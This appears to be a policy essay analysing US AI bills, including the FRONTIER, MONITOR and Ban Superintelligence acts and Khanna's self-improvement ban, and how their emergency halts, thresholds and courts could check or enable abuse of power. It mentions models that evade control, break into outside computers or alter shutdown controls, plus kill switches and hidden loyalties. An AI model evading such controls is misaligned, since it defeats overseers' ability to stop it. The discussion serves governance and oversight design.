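Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see this as putting the Trump administration's current practice into law. That would be an improvement for companies, which would at least know they needed a license and could ask for one. The act would do less about self-improvement, because it would not cover companies' internal use of their models.

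Private evaluators called independent verification organizations would do the testing under both MONITOR and FRONTIER, so an official who wanted a particular verdict would have to influence an outside body as well as the department. However, the July text of the FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce under secretary grant and revoke these evaluators' licenses. One ground for revocation is that changes in technology have made an evaluator's methods obsolete. Because the field changes within months, an official could claim this about almost any evaluator.

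*Congress moves at tech pace* reports that Rep. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. The bill contained the core of a 269-page discussion draft but left out its protections for whistleblowers. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. The July text is still a useful model because it sets out an emergency power and its limits in detail.

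According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, internal use or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk would be the risk of a single incident that caused more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. In that incident, the model would have to help with a weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

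The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, and it would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it on a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and what the company must do to end it. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington. Congress would receive every order. These limits would address several of the complaints about the Fable letter.

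The definitions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) are a weaker check than its procedure. The act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk," so "imminent" applies to the risk rather than the harm. A secretary could argue that a model poses a foreseeable risk today of a disaster in five years, and halt it as an emergency.

The definitions may also fail to cover the training of a successor model. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations and that someone makes available or uses in commerce. A company that had just begun a training run could argue that no such model existed yet. The secretary would reply that the power to suspend "development" must cover training, and a judge might well agree. But the company would have a serious argument in the case where an early halt is most useful.

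The list of catastrophic risks does not cover a model that helps an officeholder stay in power unlawfully. The definition also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity. An evaluator could therefore approve a model that put one official's orders above the law, as long as it did not help build weapons, commit the listed crimes or escape control.

Section 8 of the July bill would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary therefore could not avoid the act's hearings by writing an export letter about the same danger. But the secretary might still be able to write a letter citing a different reason, such as use by a foreign military intelligence service, the reason Lutnick gave in June.

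### What an adjustable threshold would permit

On September 23, Senator Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced development until the department has rules and a review process, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Companies that broke the law would face the "corporate death penalty," and individuals up to 20 years in prison.

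The summary defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The ban's scope would depend on how broad that range is and which humans the AI is compared with. Existing models outperform most people at many kinds of intellectual work, so a strict secretary might find that the ban covers some of them.

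The department would issue permits for advanced AI below that level. Wilkins reports that the secretary would have total authority to define "advanced," and that the threshold could change with the technology. The secretary could also demand complete access to a laboratory's digital and physical infrastructure.

The secretary could use such a threshold to favor a political ally. Suppose a company that has criticized the president plans a training run of 4 × 10^26 operations. Another company, whose owner supports the president, has more efficient methods and expects to train an equally capable model with 2 × 10^26. If the secretary sets the threshold at 3 × 10^26, only the critic needs a permit. The rule mentions neither company, and the secretary can defend it as a reasonable estimate of where danger begins. If the critic redesigns its run to use less computing power, the secretary can lower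 the threshold.

A secretary could also abuse the opening pause. It would bind every developer until the department finished its rules, so working slowly would prolong it. The first company to get a permit would then be the only one allowed to train. That would be a state monopoly in which the executive chose the project, even though the bill is meant only to stop dangerous AI.

Two other bills would prevent this by restricting changes to the threshold. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it, and any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication. Under the 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the energy secretary could propose a new definition of the systems covered, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier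 AI*.

Because these rigid thresholds can only rise, more and more dangerous models would escape the law if computing needs keep falling. Davidson and colleagues report a decline of about two-thirds a year. At that rate, a model equal to one that took 10^26 operations would take about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later and 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. A reasonable compromise would let officials immediately lower the threshold for every developer, but the change would lapse after a few months unless Congress approved it.

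### Self-improvement bans and the wording on nationalization

Rep. Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act addresses self-improvement most directly. It would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own goals or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. According to a summary Khanna gave CNBC, relayed in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), the agency would license both training and deployment and regulate advanced chips. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report to the agency. Employees who disabled safeguards or kill switches would face criminal penalties.

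The term "recursively self-improve" will be difficult to define. If it means full automation, few developers would need approval at first, but if it covers any model that writes code for its successor, every frontier developer would need approval on the day the law took effect. The penalties for disabling a kill switch would protect the public from reckless staff but could also punish an engineer who disabled one to block an unlawful shutdown order.

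The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, would set up a testing program in the Energy Department and tell it to develop proposed options for oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures," if superintelligence seemed likely. Commentators sometimes describe the bill as a step toward nationalization, but it would not authorize a takeover, and the government would need another law to act on the program's proposals.

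The bill would forbid a company to deploy an advanced model unless it took part in the program and supplied information on request. It would not require the model to pass, so a company whose model did badly would get a report on the risks but could still sell the model. "Deploy" means giving access to someone outside the developer, so internal use would need no permission. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

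The energy secretary could ask for the code, the training data and the model weights, and the bill's only limit is that the program must need them. A president who wanted exclusive access to the best AI might find this power more useful than a veto. A stricter rule would require the weights to stay on a testing network and every use to be recorded, and would make it a crime to use them for anything but testing.

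Other bills would spread similar powers across the government. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against models that could cause catastrophic harm, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The department would first consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies with a power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). That draft would override state AI laws.

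Keeping state laws would be a modest check on the president. If the federal government approved a favored company's dangerous model, California or New York could still enforce its own safety rules, and the president cannot dismiss a state attorney general. The SAFE, MONITOR and revised FRONTIER acts all leave stronger state laws in place.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers, and Politico published it in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Critics could make a milder form of this complaint about any law that replaced broad, disputed powers with a narrow one, because officials limited to defined emergencies will sometimes be unable to stop a model that turns out to be dangerous.

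### Telling the government how AI builds AI

An approver first needs to know how much of a developer's research AI is doing. In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026). The group's August framework, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), had already called for confidential disclosure of automated research to the federal government. The aim is to keep officials from missing an important advance between regular reviews.

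Useful figures would include how much computing power AI agents use for research, what share of experiments they design, and how often a person overrules them. METR had to spend eleven weeks inside one company to get this kind of information. Regular reports from every developer would show whether one was getting far ahead of the others, which matters for safety and for the concentration of power.

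Companies would still produce the numbers and could define "AI agent" or "experiment" in ways that suit them, so someone would have to audit the reports. If the reports were confidential and only the executive received them, it could use them to time a priority order or an export letter to do the most damage. Sending the reports to a congressional committee at the same time would make that harder to do unnoticed.

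Under the August framework, the government could go to court to block or halt development, internal use or public use if its other measures failed. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary gives the order and the company has to challenge it. This difference matters to a company that fears retaliation, because under the August framework it would not have to start the lawsuit.

### Standards and written reasons

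A standard in the statute makes it harder for the executive to invent a reason after choosing a target. The standard should state which dangers count and how evaluators measure them. It should also require the same treatment for companies with similar models, which would have made it difficult to exempt the fifth project in the earlier example of a secret halt.

Vague standards provide little protection. The FRONTIER Act's evaluators would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing 100,000 deaths, or 100 deaths on average. A developer that expects its model to save 200 lives through medical research could argue that it passes. Someone who thinks no company should run a risk of 100,000 deaths would conclude that it fails, and an official could adopt whichever view suited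 the applicant.

Congress can write standards long before an emergency, so they don't delay the response unless the emergency involves a danger that nobody listed. A catch-all power limited to a week or two would cover that case.

Written reasons mainly stop officials from changing their justification later, but they also give a judge something to compare with the evidence. In the Anthropic blacklisting case, the Pentagon's four-page memorandum helped show that officials had punished the company for its public statements. More careful officials would have left their hostility toward the company out of the memorandum. Written reasons are therefore much more likely to expose clumsy abuse than planned abuse, especially when the supporting facts are secret.

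An order to halt a training run could take effect immediately and lapse unless the official who issued it explained it in writing within 24 hours. An official who knows enough to halt a run can write a page explaining why in that time.

### Expiry dates

Automatic expiry prevents a temporary halt from becoming permanent through inaction. It also makes an emergency order easier to end. If the order expired unless Congress extended it by law, either house could end it by doing nothing, with no veto to override. The *Chadha* ruling would not prevent this, because Congress would be declining to pass a law, not canceling an official's decision on its own.

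The FRONTIER Act's limits are only partly of this kind, because the secretary could renew an order without Congress. A provisional order followed by a final one would last 135 days before any renewal. If the capability in question doubled every three months, a rival not subject to the order would lead by a factor of 1.4 after 45 days and 2.8 after 135 days. If it doubled every 14.6 months, the rival would lead by a factor of only about 1.2 after 135 days.

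Officials could also let one order expire and issue another the next week, citing a new risk. Because short holds add up, a limit on the total number of days each developer can be put on hold per year would restrain officials much more than a limit on the length of each order.

Expiry adds no delay at the start of an emergency, but it could end a halt while the danger continues, which is a serious objection if Congress is deadlocked. A court could address this by granting a longer extension, as long as the government had to present new evidence and not just repeat its original fears.

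### Courts that can see the secrets

Fast review would stop an executive from winning simply because a lawsuit takes too long. The FRONTIER Act would start with an expedited hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, but the section summary includes no deadline for the court review that follows. Requiring a first ruling within seven days would prevent most of the lead that a favored project could otherwise build up.

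American surveillance law works roughly this way. In an emergency the attorney general can authorize surveillance immediately but must apply to a special court within seven days. The judges see secret evidence and can appoint outside lawyers with security clearances to argue against the government. A court that reviews AI halts would also need its own technical experts, because a judge who cannot tell a dangerous test result from a harmless one would probably defer to the officials.

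Americans for Responsible Innovation's framework appears to require the government to persuade a judge before it acts, but this need not be slow. Federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side if waiting would cause irreparable harm. Such an order normally lasts no more than 14 days. A few hours could still matter if a model were spreading across outside computers, so in that kind of emergency it would be better to let officials halt the model first and go to court immediately afterward. If a training run will take three months, a judge can easily rule before officials act.

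Court review is limited because it depends on who has a reason to sue. A company will complain if the government stops it, but not if it receives a generous permit. Judges will hear about wrongful halts much more often than about favoritism, unless the law lets competitors, a state attorney general or a congressional committee challenge an approval. The executive also grants the security clearances that the lawyers need, so the court should be able to admit a lawyer whose clearance officials have delayed without good reason.

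### Protecting officials from dismissal

An official will find it hard to refuse a president who can fire them for it. Congress has often tried to prevent this by creating commissions whose members serve fixed terms and whom the president can remove only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld that protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935).

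*Trump v. Slaughter* put that precedent in question. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, without citing any of the reasons the statute allows. In September the Supreme Court let the dismissal stand while the case continued and agreed to consider whether to overrule the 1935 decision. It heard arguments that December. Dismissal protection is therefore an unreliable way to keep a new AI agency independent of the president, whatever protection commissioners can still claim.

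The case makes little difference to the SAFE and FRONTIER acts, because both rely on the commerce secretary. The president can fire the secretary, like other cabinet members, at any time for any reason. The secretary would appoint the FRONTIER Act's under secretary, so the Senate would not vote on the person who writes the rules and licenses the evaluators.

The law could also provide some of the same protection by requiring two officials from different departments to sign each approval, or by suspending an approval for 30 days if the president dismissed someone who had refused to sign it. The president could still dismiss officials, but would no longer benefit immediately from doing so. Judges already have the strongest job security in the federal government, which is another reason to require a court's agreement before a long halt.

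Protected officials can also be wrong, or too close to the industry they regulate. In an emergency, people could die if an official refused to stop a dangerous run. The president should therefore be able to order a short halt without the responsible officials' agreement, but not to approve a run they have refused. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes the same division of power for a national project.

### Equal access to models

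If only the executive has the best AI, Congress and the courts will be slower to understand what the executive is doing. Davidson and his co-authors recommend sharing advanced capabilities among several independent bodies so that no small group has exclusive use of them. A congressional committee with the same model as the White House could search thousands of approval records for signs of favoritism, or test whether an order's technical reasons made sense. According to its summary, the FRONTIER Act would give Congress the orders and a report every six months, but the summary does not mention access to the models.

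Equal access would not help legislators much if they lacked the staff to use it, or if the executive controlled the connection and could slow it down. The law should require developers to supply models directly to the legislature by a deadline, perhaps the same day that any executive agency gets a model for purposes other than testing. Opposition parties and news organizations would still depend on models sold to the public, so long delays to public release would keep them at a disadvantage.

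More users also mean more opportunities for theft. Legislative and judicial staff can reduce that risk by working through a secure server without receiving the weights. Their access would not delay an emergency halt. If a model were too dangerous for anyone to run, the fair rule would be to suspend the executive's access too, except for a small group of testers.

### More than one supplier

Having several developers allows one company's model to be used to check another's for hidden loyalties. It also helps protect against a supplier that changes its product under political pressure. An army that bought its systems from three companies would be harder for one person to use for their own purposes, provided that no single company's systems could defeat the rest.

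The check fails if all three companies depend on the same approver, who could push every model toward the same behavior or hold back two of the companies. A rule against exempting a favored company from a general halt would help, as would a legal limit on the share of military AI that one developer could supply.

Emergencies are harder to manage when there are several suppliers. If three companies have similar models and one proves dangerous, officials must secure three sets of computers, and each company may suspect that its rivals have kept going. A common reporting system and evaluators in every laboratory would shorten the delay in stopping them to hours. A single project would be quicker to stop, but only if the person who controlled it wanted it stopped.

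### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Soldiers and officials can refuse illegal orders, and the law requires them to refuse some. Legal scholars call AI systems that developers train to do the same "law-following AI". This check addresses the main danger most directly, because a president who replaced unwilling people with such systems could not make them obey every command. Davidson and his co-authors want rules against helping someone seize power, both in the documents that set out how a model should behave and in government contracts to buy it.

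The difficult cases are those where the law is unclear. A model would probably refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, but it might not know whether a president may move money between two budgets. It could be given a forged court order, or a Justice Department opinion that an illegal act is legal. A government that entrenched itself gradually would often do so through orders that were each lawful, and the model would carry them out. A government that had the model's weights could also try to train it not to refuse.

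Under a workable rule, the model would refuse only clearly unlawful orders, such as canceling an election or ignoring a final court judgment, and refer doubtful ones to a person outside the chain of command. Congress could make this a condition of every purchase. Independent evaluators would then test the version in use, since tests of the version on sale would miss any later training. Memorandum 11 would need to be amended, or at least clearly interpreted to mean that refusing an unlawful order is not interference by the supplier.

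Refusals could be dangerous in a war. If a model wrongly classified a missile defense order as illegal, even a ten-second delay might be too long, so purely defensive systems with a narrow task should probably follow preset rules instead of interpreting the law. Systems that could arrest, watch or attack people at home can wait for a second person, because an honest government rarely needs to do these things within seconds.

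### How the checks would work in an emergency

Suppose government evaluators inside a company find on a Monday that a model in training has broken into outside computers. The commerce secretary orders the company to stop the run within the hour, and gives the same order to any other developer whose checkpoints show the same behavior. By Tuesday, the company, a court and two congressional committees receive the written reasons. By the following Monday, a judge hears lawyers with security clearances for both sides. The order ends after 45 days unless the court or Congress extends it.

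None of these steps delays the halt, because they all come after it. The remaining risk is that a judge might lift a justified halt. Requiring the company to keep the model disconnected until an appeals court had looked at the case, for perhaps three more days, would reduce it.

Approvals can move much more slowly, because starting a training run a month late is rarely disastrous for a developer. The law could therefore require two signatures, publication and a chance for competitors to object before a run that would produce a much stronger model. A president might say that a foreign rival was about to take the lead and there was no time for these steps. A month's delay could matter in a close contest, so Congress might allow faster approval if the president requested it publicly and every domestic developer with a comparable plan got the same permission.
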